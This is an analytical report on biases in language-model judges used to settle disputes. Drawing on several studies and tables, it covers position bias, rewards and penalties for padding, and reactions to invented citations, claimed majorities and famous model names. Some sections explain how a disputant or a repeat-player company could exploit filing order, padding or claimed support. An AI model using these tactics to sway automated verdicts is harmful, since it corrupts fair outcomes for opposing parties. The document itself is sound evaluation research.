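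One answer in each JudgeBench pair is labelled correct, so the pair is close only for a judge that can't find the error in the other. A case with a clear answer in law may therefore still be exposed to position bias if the judge is too weak to find that answer.

In the audit, Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted the built-in reasoning of most models that have it, so that all judges worked under similar conditions and did not run out of space before giving a verdict. The four models with the largest leans, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, all ran without reasoning. Their results might be better with reasoning on, but the table does not cover that setting.

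### A judge can repeat itself and still be biased

A buyer who tests a judge by sending it the same case several times can miss its sensitivity to the order of the texts. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability in the audit, at 0.992, but it changed 19% of its MT-Bench verdicts and 37% of its JudgeBench verdicts when the texts swapped places. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and changed 12% and 22% of its verdicts on the same two benchmarks.

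Norman and colleagues call this the consistency–bias paradox. It arises because repeating the prompt keeps the texts in the same order, so a judge that favours whichever text comes first will favour the same text each time.

Swapping the two submissions changed 18% of MiniMax M2.7's verdicts, about as many as for Qwen 3 8B, but its reported lean is only 0.020. Much of the change was due to chance. About 94% of its individual runs agreed with the majority verdict for the same prompt, so an estimated 11% of verdicts would change if the same prompt were repeated. For Qwen 3 8B, the same estimate is about 1%, so nearly all its changes came from the order.

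The audit recommends that anyone using a judge with reliability above 0.95 also check that its lean is below 0.10. That limit is too generous for disputes. A lean of 0.10 means the favoured place wins 60% of the verdicts and the other place 40%, so the same submission would win 20 percentage points more often in one place than in the other.

### The October 2026 swap results

Lukassen and colleagues give the clearest comparison between older and newer judges, because they gave every judge the same pairs and recorded the direction of the bias. In the table's last column, a positive figure means that a text won more often when shown second, and a negative figure means that it won more often when shown first.

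| Judge | Verdicts changed by the swap | Excess, with 95% interval (points) | Change in wins on moving to second place (better text / worse text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Language models, 2024** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 37 (32 to 42) | −42 / −36 |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 21 (17 to 25) | −22 / −23 |
| **Language models, 2026** | | | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 3 (1 to 5) | 0 / −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 3 (1 to 6) | 0 / +1 |
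| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 1 (−1 to 3) | −2 / 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 6 (2 to 10) | −6 / −8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 6 (2 to 9) | −2 / +1 |
| **Typed decision models** | | | |
| Jev | 10% | 8 (6 to 11) | +5 / +6 |
| Perplexity Decider | 8% | 8 (5 to 10) | 0 / 0 |
| D1 | 13% | 12 (9 to 16) | −8 / −11 |
| Clef | 14% | 14 (11 to 17) | +7 / +9 |
| Solar Decide | 24% | 15 (11 to 20) | −14 / −17 |
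| Kev | 19% | 19 (15 to 23) | +7 / +16 |
| Clef Flash | 19% | 19 (16 to 23) | +14 / +12 |
| Tev1 | 24% | 24 (20 to 29) | +19 / +17 |

The researchers count a model as having a position bias only if its whole interval lies above 5 points. All eight typed decision models meet this standard, and none of the 2026 language models does. A bias of more than 5 points is still possible for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5, because their intervals extend past 5 points.

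A judge with a small excess may still change its verdict fairly often after a swap. Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 each changed 15% of their verdicts when the texts were swapped, but they also change about 9% when the same prompt is repeated. Clef, which its developers built from Qwen3.8-27B, repeats every verdict when the prompt is unchanged. It changed about as many verdicts as Qwen after the swap (13.9% against 14.8%), but none of its changes were due to chance.

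Since 2024, the excess on these pairs has fallen from 21 points or more to 6 or less, although some of the models may have seen the pairs in training.

### What is known of the causes

Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias came either from the training data or from the way language models process text, but they did not test either explanation. These models process text from left to right, so the first submission can affect how the model processes the second, but not the reverse.

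Two studies from 2025, cited by Shi and colleagues, provide some evidence for this explanation. They changed how a model encodes the position of words and how it relates earlier words to later ones, and Shi and colleagues describe the changes as effective in eliminating the bias. Such changes require access to the model's internals, so nobody outside the companies can try them on closed models such as GPT or Claude. For the same reason, Shi and colleagues could not test whether size or design mattered in the closed models, and grouped them by family instead.

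The models read from left to right, which can explain why order matters but not which position a model favours. Qwen3.8-27B slightly favours the first text. Of its two descendants, Clef favours the second text and Perplexity Decider favours neither. Later training, or the way each model returns its verdict, must have caused these differences.

Lukassen and colleagues list four possible reasons why typed decision models show a bias that current language models have largely lost:

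- the extra training that turns a language model into a decision model;
- the structured form of the request;
- the missing explanation, since only the language models in the study wrote one before their verdict;
- the method of reading the verdict from the model.

The experiment changed all four at once, so it can't separate their effects. A useful test would be to ask Qwen3.8-27B for a verdict without an explanation. If its position bias rose to the level of Clef's, the missing explanation would be the likely cause.

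Reasoning before the verdict may reduce the bias. In the 2026 audit, Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built for reasoning (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) would all have leans below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. This result doesn't show whether reasoning helps, because the researchers had switched off or limited the models' reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lean of 0.004 with its optional reasoning off, so a model can have a small lean without it.

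Telling a judge to ignore the order has a limited effect at best. In the October 2026 study, all eight typed decision models were given this instruction and still changed verdicts when the submissions were swapped. The study did not include a version without the instruction, which may have reduced the bias. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the operator has to design the request to remove the effect, for example by asking in both orders.

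The layout of the prompt also matters. Moving the same content into separate labelled fields cut Solar Decide's average shift towards the first text from 12 percentage points to almost zero. Swapping the two texts still changed a quarter of its verdicts, as before, but the changes no longer favoured one position. For Tev1, the new layout doubled the average shift towards the second text.

### What a disputant can do with the order

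The operator usually sets the order, and may use a template that arranges the submissions by order of filing, by party name or at random. The parties may never learn which order was used.

A party can sometimes influence the order by choosing when to file. If a builder wants payment and the owner wants compensation for defects, either could start the case, and whoever files first becomes the claimant. The builder can therefore get first place in the prompt by filing first, provided the operator keeps the filing order. Filing first also has consequences that matter more than position bias, such as who must prove the claim and who gets to reply to the other side.

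It is hard to predict which position a judge will favour, even from its model family. Claude-v1 favoured the first text in 2023, the Claude 3 models in the study by Shi and colleagues favoured the second, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 favours neither.

Even knowing the exact model may not be enough to predict which position it favours, because the direction can change with the task. Shi and colleagues scored position bias from −1, for a judge that always picks the first text, to 1, for one that always picks the second. GPT-4 scored 0.02 on MT-Bench and −0.13 on DevBench, while Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored 0.01 and 0.22. The judge could declare a tie on only one of the two sets, so the questions may not be the only cause of the difference. GPT-4o scored −0.12 on both sets and also favoured the first text in the October 2026 study.

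Results for the same model can differ greatly between studies. GPT-3.5 Turbo heavily favoured the first text in October 2026, but in the study by Shi and colleagues it scored 0.06 on MT-Bench, a slight preference for the second. The published audit of 21 judges would not help a disputant either, because it does not report which position each judge favoured.

The figures from Lukassen and colleagues give an estimate of how much a party that knows only the type of judge could gain from its place in the order. On average, the five language models of 2026 chose a text about 2 points more often when it came first than when it came second, and most of that difference came from Qwen3.8-27B. The eight typed decision models, on average, chose a text about 4 points more often when it came second. These averages are small because some models favor the first text and others the second. A party who knew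 that the judge was Tev1, and that it behaved the same way on legal arguments, could gain 18 points by going second.

The cases in which order decides the verdict partly overlap between judges. When swapping the submissions changes one typed decision model's verdict, it changes another's 32% of the time, compared with 14% when the first model's verdict stays the same. Among the 2026 language models, the figures are 14% and 9%. A party with a simulator could look for a case that order decides, but a party with no trial runs can only assume that order is more likely to decide a close case.

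Some parties have more control than an ordinary disputant. A company that appears in thousands of similar disputes with its customers may help choose the provider, the judge model or the template. It can also compare results over many cases and learn which position wins more often. If customers always file first, a judge that favours the second text would give the company an advantage in every close case, and customers would see no sign of this in the company's submissions.

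A party who has already lost may find position bias more useful as grounds for an objection. If the operator agrees to rerun the case with the texts swapped and the verdict changes, the party has a reason to question the result. A single changed verdict is weak evidence, though, because a judge such as Claude Haiku 5.5 changes about one verdict in eleven when it judges the same texts again in the same order. The operator would have to run each order several times to find out whether the order or chance had decided the case.

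## Length and padding

Verbosity bias is a preference for text that is longer but adds no facts. In 2023, two of the three judges that Zheng and colleagues tested almost always preferred padded text. The leading language models of 2026 tend to mark padding down, so a disputant who pads a statement is now more likely to lose votes than to win them. The published results conflict, however, partly because researchers have measured different things and called them all verbosity.

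### Three ways to make a text longer

Suppose a roofer writes: "Rain delayed the roof by four weeks." He can lengthen this in three ways.

- He can add substance: "Rain delayed the roof by four weeks. It rained on 19 of the 28 days, and clause 8 of the contract extends the deadline for rain."
- He can use more words for the same substance: "It should be noted that, owing to the rain which unfortunately prevailed at the time, completion of the roof took place some four weeks later than planned."
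- He can repeat himself: "Rain delayed the roof by four weeks. The reason for the four-week delay was rain."

A judge should give the first version more weight if the new facts are true and relevant. Only a preference for the second or third version is a bias. The distinction between substance and padding is not always clear, since a short restatement can help the reader of a long document. An extra argument counts as substance even when it is weak, so experiments that vary the number of arguments in a legal submission do not measure the effect of padding.

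When texts naturally differ in length, they tend to differ in all three ways at once, so a tester who compares them can't tell which difference affected the judge's verdict. Deliberate padding avoids this problem if the writer, usually another language model, adds nothing new.

### The repetitive-list test of 2023

To test whether judges reward repetition, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A judge failed if it rated the new answer above the old one.

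Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). The judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so they could recognise equality when nothing disguised it.

With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. GPT-4 had also written the padding it later judged. But the gap between GPT-4 and the other two judges is far too large to be due to chance, and it was an early sign that susceptibility to padding depends on the judge.

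### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval is an automatic ranking of chatbots. A version of GPT-4 compares each chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, and the chatbot's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a developer could easily raise this score by asking the model for more detail. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate rose to 64.3% when they told it to give more detail and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

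Some of that movement may be deserved, because a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful. Dubois and colleagues did not try to separate substance from padding. They estimated instead what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long, using a logistic regression fitted to the judge's verdicts. For a chatbot $m$, the baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the regression predicts the probability that the judge prefers the chatbot:

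$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \mathrm{logistic}\left[(\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right].$$

The first term is the general difference in strength between the two models. The second is the effect of length, where $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $s$ is its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off, so once one answer is much longer than the other, further length adds little. The third term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, which may affect one model more than the other.

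After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over the instructions. The baseline's win rate then ranged only from 41.9% for the concise version to 51.6% for the detailed one. The corrected chatbot ranking also matched human votes on Chatbot Arena more closely, with a correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94. This suggests that the judge had given length more weight than people do.

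The method cannot correct the verdict in a single dispute. It needs hundreds of comparisons to estimate the effect of length, and it removes any advantage correlated with length, including one a party earned by adding facts. An operator could still use it on a large archive of verdicts to find out whether longer submissions win more often than they should.

### Conflicting results from 2026

Norman and colleagues audited 21 judges and found almost no relation between length and verdict. For each judge, they correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the verdict. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlations ranged from 0.0004 for MiniMax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini. At 0.01, length accounts for about one ten-thousandth of the variation in verdicts. The researchers recommend that testers who use a standard pairwise prompt stop giving verbosity bias a prominent place,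 but they caution that they tried only one prompt and one measure.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a comparison of remedies published in April 2026, found the opposite for most of its judges. (Shi and colleagues' study of position bias has the same main title but is a separate work.) Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write short answers to 50 questions and then expand them without adding new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Judges could pick either answer or declare a tie, and a tie was the correct verdict.

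Soumik's score is the share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter one. If ties were split equally, a score of +0.40 would mean the longer text won 70% of the time. All five of his judges were also in the audit, so the two studies can be compared model by model.

| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the longer text, simple prompt (Soumik) | Step-by-step prompt (Soumik) | Steps, criteria and both orders (Soumik) |
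|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With the simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter text by only six verdicts out of 50, a margin that could be chance if it declared few ties. The preference reversed when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis. After the same change, GPT-4o went from nearly neutral to clearly preferring the longer text. A model's length preference is therefore not fixed, and an operator may change it by rewriting the prompt.

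(One of the summary claims in Soumik's text still describes every judge as preferring the shorter answer. It is apparently left over from an earlier calculation that confused length with position, and his corrected figures contradict it.)

Soumik also tested whether judges prefer answers with more substance. He took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each at the end of a sentence to about 40% of its length. With the simple prompt, the judges picked the complete answer in 88 to 100% of the pairs. This is weak evidence that Llama 3.3 70B prefers substance, because a judge that just prefers long texts would make the same choice. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which favoured the longer text when it had more content but not when the extra length was only filler.

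In the October 2026 rerun of CALM, Lukassen and colleagues padded the worse and the better answer in turn, adding words without changing the substance. One padded solution begins, "The magazine, interestingly enough, is priced at exactly half the cost of the book." The table gives the share of verdicts for the better answer.

| Judge | Original pairs | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
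|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024 set) | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o (2024 set) | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |
| Typed decision models, median | 99% | 99% | 94% |

Padding an answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose it, whichever answer was padded. The worse answer's win rate rose from 14% to 28%. Padding had little effect on GPT-4o's verdicts. It made all five 2026 language models less likely to choose the padded answer, and when that was the better answer, the effect in each model was large enough to count as a bias under the study's 5-point standard.

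The penalty has little visible effect on the worse answer, which had won only 2 to 6% of the verdicts to begin with. For GPT-6.1 Sol, its share fell from 6% to 2%, a drop of only four percentage points that still removed most of its wins.

The typed decision models vary more. Jev, Kev and D1 were biased against the better answer when it was padded. Clef Flash was biased toward padding whether it was on the better or the worse answer, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 86% when the worse answer was padded.

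Some of the verdicts that turned against a padded answer may be right, because padding can make the better answer less clear, and clarity may be what made it better. No human raters checked whether the padded answer was still the better of the two.

### Why the results disagree

The audit used answers that chatbots had written naturally, whereas the other two studies used deliberate padding. A judge that favors substance and penalizes padding could show no correlation with length across natural answers, because the two effects cancel out. This might explain the results for Claude Sonnet 4, but not those for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two chose the longer text whether it had more content or only more words, so they should have shown a clear positive correlation with length in the audit.

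Soumik's texts may exaggerate the effect of padding, because a 64-word answer can look thin and nearly tripling its length may make it seem more complete. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also supposed to lengthen the original answers, but in 16 of the 50 pairs its version was shorter. Soumik counted a verdict for the original in those pairs as a verdict for length, so they did not measure padding as he had intended.

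The age of the judges also matters. Soumik's study appeared in 2026, but he ran the experiments between April and June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured longer texts in his test, while Gemini 3.8 Flash penalised padding in the rerun a year later. The difference could come from the newer model or from the newer test.

Lukassen and colleagues warned every judge in the prompt not to let length influence the decision, while Soumik, in the simple prompt, asked only for a verdict and the reasons for it. The warning may have helped, but it did not stop GPT-3.5 Turbo from rewarding padding. It also seems to have made little difference to GPT-4o, the only judge in all three studies, which was close to neutral both with the warning and with Soumik's simple prompt. None of the three studies ran the same padded pairs with and without the warning, so its effect is uncertain.

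The audit's correlations look doubtful because they are smaller than chance alone should produce. Norman and colleagues used 2,391 pairs in both orders, for 4,782 verdicts per judge. Even if every judge ignored length, random variation would give about one in three a correlation beyond ±0.014. None of the 21 judges had a correlation that large. The judges all read the same answers, so their random errors are not fully independent, but such a narrow range is still odd.

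An error in handling the swapped pairs could produce this pattern. Suppose one answer is 100 words longer than the other, and the judge prefers the longer one in both orders. In the first order, the verdict is "first" and the difference in length (first minus second) is +100. After the swap, the verdict is "second" and the difference should be −100. If the program kept the +100, the two verdicts would cancel out, and a judge that always chose the longer text would have a correlation of zero.

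Only pairs with unstable verdicts would then contribute anything. For a judge that changes its verdict on 9% of pairs, which is about the median in the audit, chance would produce correlations of roughly 0.006. Most of the published values are that size or smaller. This is a conjecture, because the published definition doesn't specify how the calculation treats the swapped order or ties. Norman and colleagues plan to release their code and all the verdicts, which would let anyone check. Until someone does, the audit is weak evidence that judges ignore length.

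### Whether people also favour longer texts

Even a correct correlation between length and a judge's preferences has to be compared with the correlation for human readers on the same pairs, and the bias is the difference between the two. If careful readers prefer the longer of two answers because it usually contains more, a good judge should too, and a correlation of zero would mean that the judge undervalues substance.

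Norman and colleagues do not include the human figure in their main results. There is reason to expect it to be positive, because MT-Bench compares strong chatbots with weak ones, and weak ones can be brief because they have nothing to add. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks for three ways a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. The weaker model, LLaMA-13B, repeats a phrase about the money supply three times. Vicuna-13B explains the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment, which takes several times as many words.

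The audit's judges agreed with the human raters on 79 to 85% of the non-tied MT-Bench comparisons. If the raters favoured longer answers, it would be surprising for all 21 judges to agree with them so often but show no correlation with length. The human votes are public, so calculating their correlation with length would be an easy way to test the audit's result.

Other data suggest that people favour longer answers somewhat, but less than the language-model judges of 2023 and 2024 did. Saito and colleagues (2023), cited by Lukassen and colleagues, found that these judges prefer longer answers more than humans do. AlpacaEval also matched human votes better after it was corrected for length, which suggests the same. This evidence doesn't show how human arbitrators react to a padded legal submission, which they have to read in full.

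### What a disputant gains or loses by padding

The value of padding depends on the judge, and a party with no trial runs usually doesn't know how the judge treats length.

Padding a text makes a weak judge more likely to choose it. In the rerun, padding made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose a text 9 points more often when it was the better of the two and 13 points more often when it was the worse. Few operators would choose such an old model today, but Clef Flash, a typed decision model from 2026, also gave padded texts 5 to 6 points more.

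Some stronger models from 2025 may also reward padding. By Soumik's figures, with ties split equally, Llama 3.3 70B would give the longer of two equivalent texts 72% of the verdicts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would give it 70%. Padding alone probably helps less than this, because his test pairs have faults.

A party gains almost nothing by padding its text when the judge is a strong model such as GPT-4o, at least under the rerun's prompt. GPT-4o chose the padded text 2 points more often when it was the worse one and 4 points less often when it was the better one. Soumik's results suggest that a prompt asking for detailed analysis could make the same model favour length, but the parties may never see the prompt.

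If a judge prefers concise texts, a party that pads its text loses votes, and it loses far more if it has the better case. Averaged over the five language models of 2026, the better text lost 14 points when it was padded, and the worse text lost about 2. The better text lost the most with GPT-6.1 Sol, at 19 points, and the least with Qwen3.8-27B, at 10.

A party can't count on getting a judge less affected by padding, because padded texts that fail with one model are more likely to fail with others. When padding the better answer changed one 2026 language model's verdict, it also changed another model's verdict 46% of the time, compared with 10% when the first model's verdict stayed the same.

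Padding could change more verdicts in a close case than it did on the rerun's easier pairs. Soumik's pairs are more evenly matched, because both texts were meant to have the same content, but he tested no model released after mid-2025. Nobody in these studies tested late-2026 judges on two evenly matched texts with one of them padded.

Cutting too much is also risky. The judges Soumik tested nearly always preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, and the concise version of GPT-4 Turbo lost more than three-quarters of its comparisons in AlpacaEval. A party with a good case does best to include every relevant fact and argument, and to state each once.

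A party with a poor case has less reason to avoid padding. It will probably lose anyway, so a penalty of a point or two hardly matters, and if the operator has chosen a cheap judge that favors long texts, the padding may win the case. A length limit would leave less room for padding, even if the operator doesn't know how the judge responds to length.

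## False citations, credentials and claimed support

Adding an invented citation hurts a disputant's case with current judges, even though it can make a weak point look well supported. In the October 2026 rerun of CALM, the language models of 2026 were far less likely to choose an answer once it carried an invented citation. A false claim that most people prefer a text did win some extra verdicts, mainly from typed decision models.

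### How testers add a false source

To test for authority bias, a researcher shows a judge the same two texts twice, the second time with an invented source attached to one of them. In CALM, the source is a web address, a quotation from a famous politician or scientist, or a book reference with an author, year and page number. GPT-4-Turbo made up these sources from templates, with instructions to keep them plausible.

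Ye and colleagues illustrate the test with two answers to the question of which number is larger, 3.11 or 3.8. The wrong answer, 3.11, cites page 143 of *Advanced Algorithms for Computational Mathematics* by R. Patel. The reference has no bearing on which number is larger, so a judge that switches to 3.11 because of it has made a clear mistake.

A language-model judge can't work out alone whether a four-week delay to a roofing job is normal. If the roofer cites a handbook that says it is, the judge has good reason to believe the roofer, provided the handbook exists. Without access to a library or the web, the judge can only guess whether it exists from how plausible the reference looks.

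### Results from 2024

According to Lukassen and colleagues, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that fake references swayed both human and language-model judges. They may therefore sway a human arbitrator too. CALM took its three kinds of reference from Chen and colleagues' study and tested them on six models. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed.

| Judge | Book | Quotation | Web address | Same prompt repeated |
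|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 37.2% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 9.4% |
| GLM-4 | 23.5% | 24.2% | 13.4% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2 | 21.5% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 20.0% | 25.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 15.9% | 15.9% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Claude-3.5 | 14.4% | 14.4% | 11.6% | 8.5% |

Web addresses changed the fewest verdicts for every model. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because web addresses are short and familiar to the models. ChatGPT changed the most verdicts in response to all three types of citation, while GPT-4-Turbo changed hardly more than it did on a repeat of the same prompt.

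These are flip rates, so they don't show whether the judges moved towards the citation or away from it. Ye and colleagues concluded that judges openly favour answers with citations, and gave an example in which GPT-3.5 Turbo compared two answers about extreme poverty. It first chose the better answer, but switched after the researchers added an invented web address to the other one, which it praised for its World Bank statistics. Those statistics were there before the address was added, and the judge's explanation never mentions the address. GPT-3.5 Turbo also changes about one verdict in eleven by chance, so the example is weak evidence that judges trust citations.

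### The judges of 2026 mark false citations down

Lukassen and colleagues recorded the direction and added each citation once to the better answer and once to the worse. The last column of the table below averages the two placements. If citations had no effect, the text with the citation would win 50% of the verdicts in that column.

| Judge | Better text wins, no citation | Better text wins, citation on worse text | Better text wins, citation on better text | Text with the citation wins |
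|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024 set) | 59% | 47% | 65% | 59% |
| GPT-4o (2024 set) | 62% | 75% | 48% | 37% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% | 22% |
| Typed decision models, median | 66% | 81% | 41% | 29% |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the citation. GPT-4o already penalised it, so at least part of the change that CALM recorded for GPT-4o in 2024 may also have been a penalty for the citation. The five language models from 2026 chose the text with the citation in only 21% of verdicts on average. All eight typed decision models penalised it too, though Clef Flash only slightly.

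An invented citation hurt a text much more than padding did, though the padding tests used easier pairs. Across the five 2026 models, the better text lost 36 points on average when it included the citation, and the worse text lost 23.

The type of source mattered less than which answer carried it. When the better answer carried the source, the typical 2026 language model changed 41% of its verdicts for a quotation, 40% for a book and 31% for a web address. When the worse answer carried it, the model changed between 21% and 23% of its verdicts for each type.

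As with padding, different models tend to apply the penalty in the same cases. A citation on the better answer changed one 2026 language model's verdict in 60% of the cases where it changed another's, and in 23% of the cases where it did not.

The penalty may be sound judgment rather than a bias, since a made-up source is an inaccuracy. But some of the citations were also out of place, such as a book reference at the end of a role-play character's speech, so a judge could have penalized them for being false or just for being out of place.

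A party who cites real sources has little to fear if the judges penalized the citations for looking invented, but would also be marked down if the judges penalize any bracketed reference at the end of a text. Readers expect legal submissions, unlike chatbot answers, to cite authority, and the American Arbitration Association asks parties for it in its procedure.

Penalising a false citation can produce the wrong winner, even when the penalty is justified. Suppose a homeowner has the better claim, but the chatbot that drafted her statement made up a building standard. A human arbitrator could strike out the reference, criticise her for it and still find in her favour based on the photographs and the contract. In the rerun, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the better text only 27% of the time when that text included an invented source.

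### Claimed majorities

Claims of popular support can also influence a judge. CALM tests this with a sentence saying that 60, 70, 80 or 90% of people believe one answer is better. The sentence easily swayed the 2024 judges, though Ye and colleagues don't specify which answer it favoured. GPT-4o changed 21% of its verdicts and Claude-3.5 changed 39%, compared with 7.5% and 8.5% when they simply judged again.

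In the rerun, the sentence always supported the worse answer. The figures below are the change in how often a judge chose that answer.

| Judge | Change in wins for the answer with the claimed majority (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +17 |
| GPT-4o | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +9 |
| Perplexity Decider | +26 |
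| Clef | +27 |
| Typed decision models, median | +15 |

None of the 2026 language models met the study's 5-point standard for a bias, but five of the eight typed decision models did. Perplexity Decider and Clef followed the claimed majority about three times as much as Qwen3.8-27B, the model they are built on, so something in the conversion must have increased the effect.

In one explanation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the claim that 90% of people preferred the other answer, wrote that popularity is not a measure of accuracy, and kept to its choice. Typed decision models write no explanation, but Lukassen and colleagues did not test whether that makes them more susceptible.

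Larger claimed majorities changed more verdicts. The typical typed decision model changed 13% of its verdicts when the claimed majority was 60%, and 20% when it was 90%. For the typical 2026 language model, the share rose from 7% to 11%. Ye and colleagues found no such pattern in 2024, when Claude-3.5 changed more verdicts for a 60% majority than for a 90% one.

The effect of the sentence can also depend on where it appears in the request. In the main test, it was in the same block of text as the two answers, and Clef's average probability for the answer the sentence supported rose by 26 points. When the researchers moved the sentence to a separate field labelled "note", the rise was only 7 points. For Jev, the same change increased the rise slightly, from 17 points to 20.

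A disputant can't usually produce this exact cue, because the sentence stood outside both answers, where it could pass for information from the operator. A party can only make such a claim inside its own submission, for example by writing that nine in ten roofers would have done the same. A judge may discount the claim as part of the party's argument. The judge may also be right to give it some weight, since trade custom can be relevant when a contract doesn't cover the point. The rerun didn't place the claim inside an answer, so its figures probably overestimate the effect a disputant could get, though nobody has checked.

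### Famous names and a party's own credentials

CALM also tests the effect of a well-known name. The names of language models replace "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" throughout the prompt. In the rerun, the worse answer had the name of a strong current model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and the better answer had the name of an older one, such as Mistral-7B. (How a judge treats text from its own model family is a separate question, which the next section covers.)

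The famous name had little effect on four of the five 2026 language models, with changes between −3 and +1 points. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it 10 points more often, but the interval for its excess was too wide to establish a bias. Among the typed decision models, Kev and Tev1 each moved 13 points towards the famous name.

A label of this kind tells the judge who supposedly wrote the text, whereas a party to a dispute claims credentials for itself. A roofer might mention thirty years in the trade, or a claimant might sign as a chartered engineer. Such a statement is sometimes real evidence, since an engineer's opinion on whether a roof was safe deserves more weight than a layman's. It becomes a cue when the qualification is false or irrelevant, as an engineering qualification would be in a dispute that is only about an unpaid invoice.

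CALM, its rerun and the two studies described below did not test what a party gains by stating its own credentials. Lukassen and colleagues mention a related 2026 study by Michele Loi, but it still concerns attribution, namely how typed decision models respond to the source of an argument.

The rerun's closest figure for a claimed credential comes from its "software engineer" control note, which resembles a relevant credential because many of the questions involve code. The note changed the verdicts of the 2026 language models by no more than 2 points beyond chance. This is a poor substitute for testing a credential directly, because the note described a chatbot that "identifies as" an engineer, not a person with a qualification, and it again appeared outside the answers.

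A researcher could easily test the effect of a credential by taking pairs of legal submissions, adding the credential to each side in turn, and varying whether it is relevant to the disputed point. Until someone does this, neither the size nor the direction of the effect is known. The result for invented citations is a reason not to assume that impressive details help.

### Whether citations make models believe a claim

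*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) is a much larger study of citations outside the setting of a contest. It introduced AuthorityBench, a benchmark of 220,564 prompts built from 110,282 claims in law, medicine, science and general knowledge. Each claim is either true or false, and each citation is either real or fabricated, which gives four combinations of about 55,000 prompts each. Each claim also appears without a citation for comparison.

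Khurana and colleagues tested seven models, three on the full set of prompts and four on a sample of 15,000. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, labelled each response as factually wrong or not. Adding any citation, even a real one, raised the error rate of all seven models when averaged over true and false claims.

| Model | Errors on true claims, no citation | Errors on true claims, fabricated citation | Effect of a fabricated citation on errors about false claims |
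|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | fewer |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | more |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | more |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | more |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | almost none |

Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 made more errors about true claims and fewer about false ones, so blind trust in sources doesn't explain their higher error rates. One would expect this pattern if a citation made the models more likely to reject whatever it accompanied, and it agrees with the penalty in the rerun. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors about both kinds of claim, so a greater tendency to reject cited claims can't alone explain their results.

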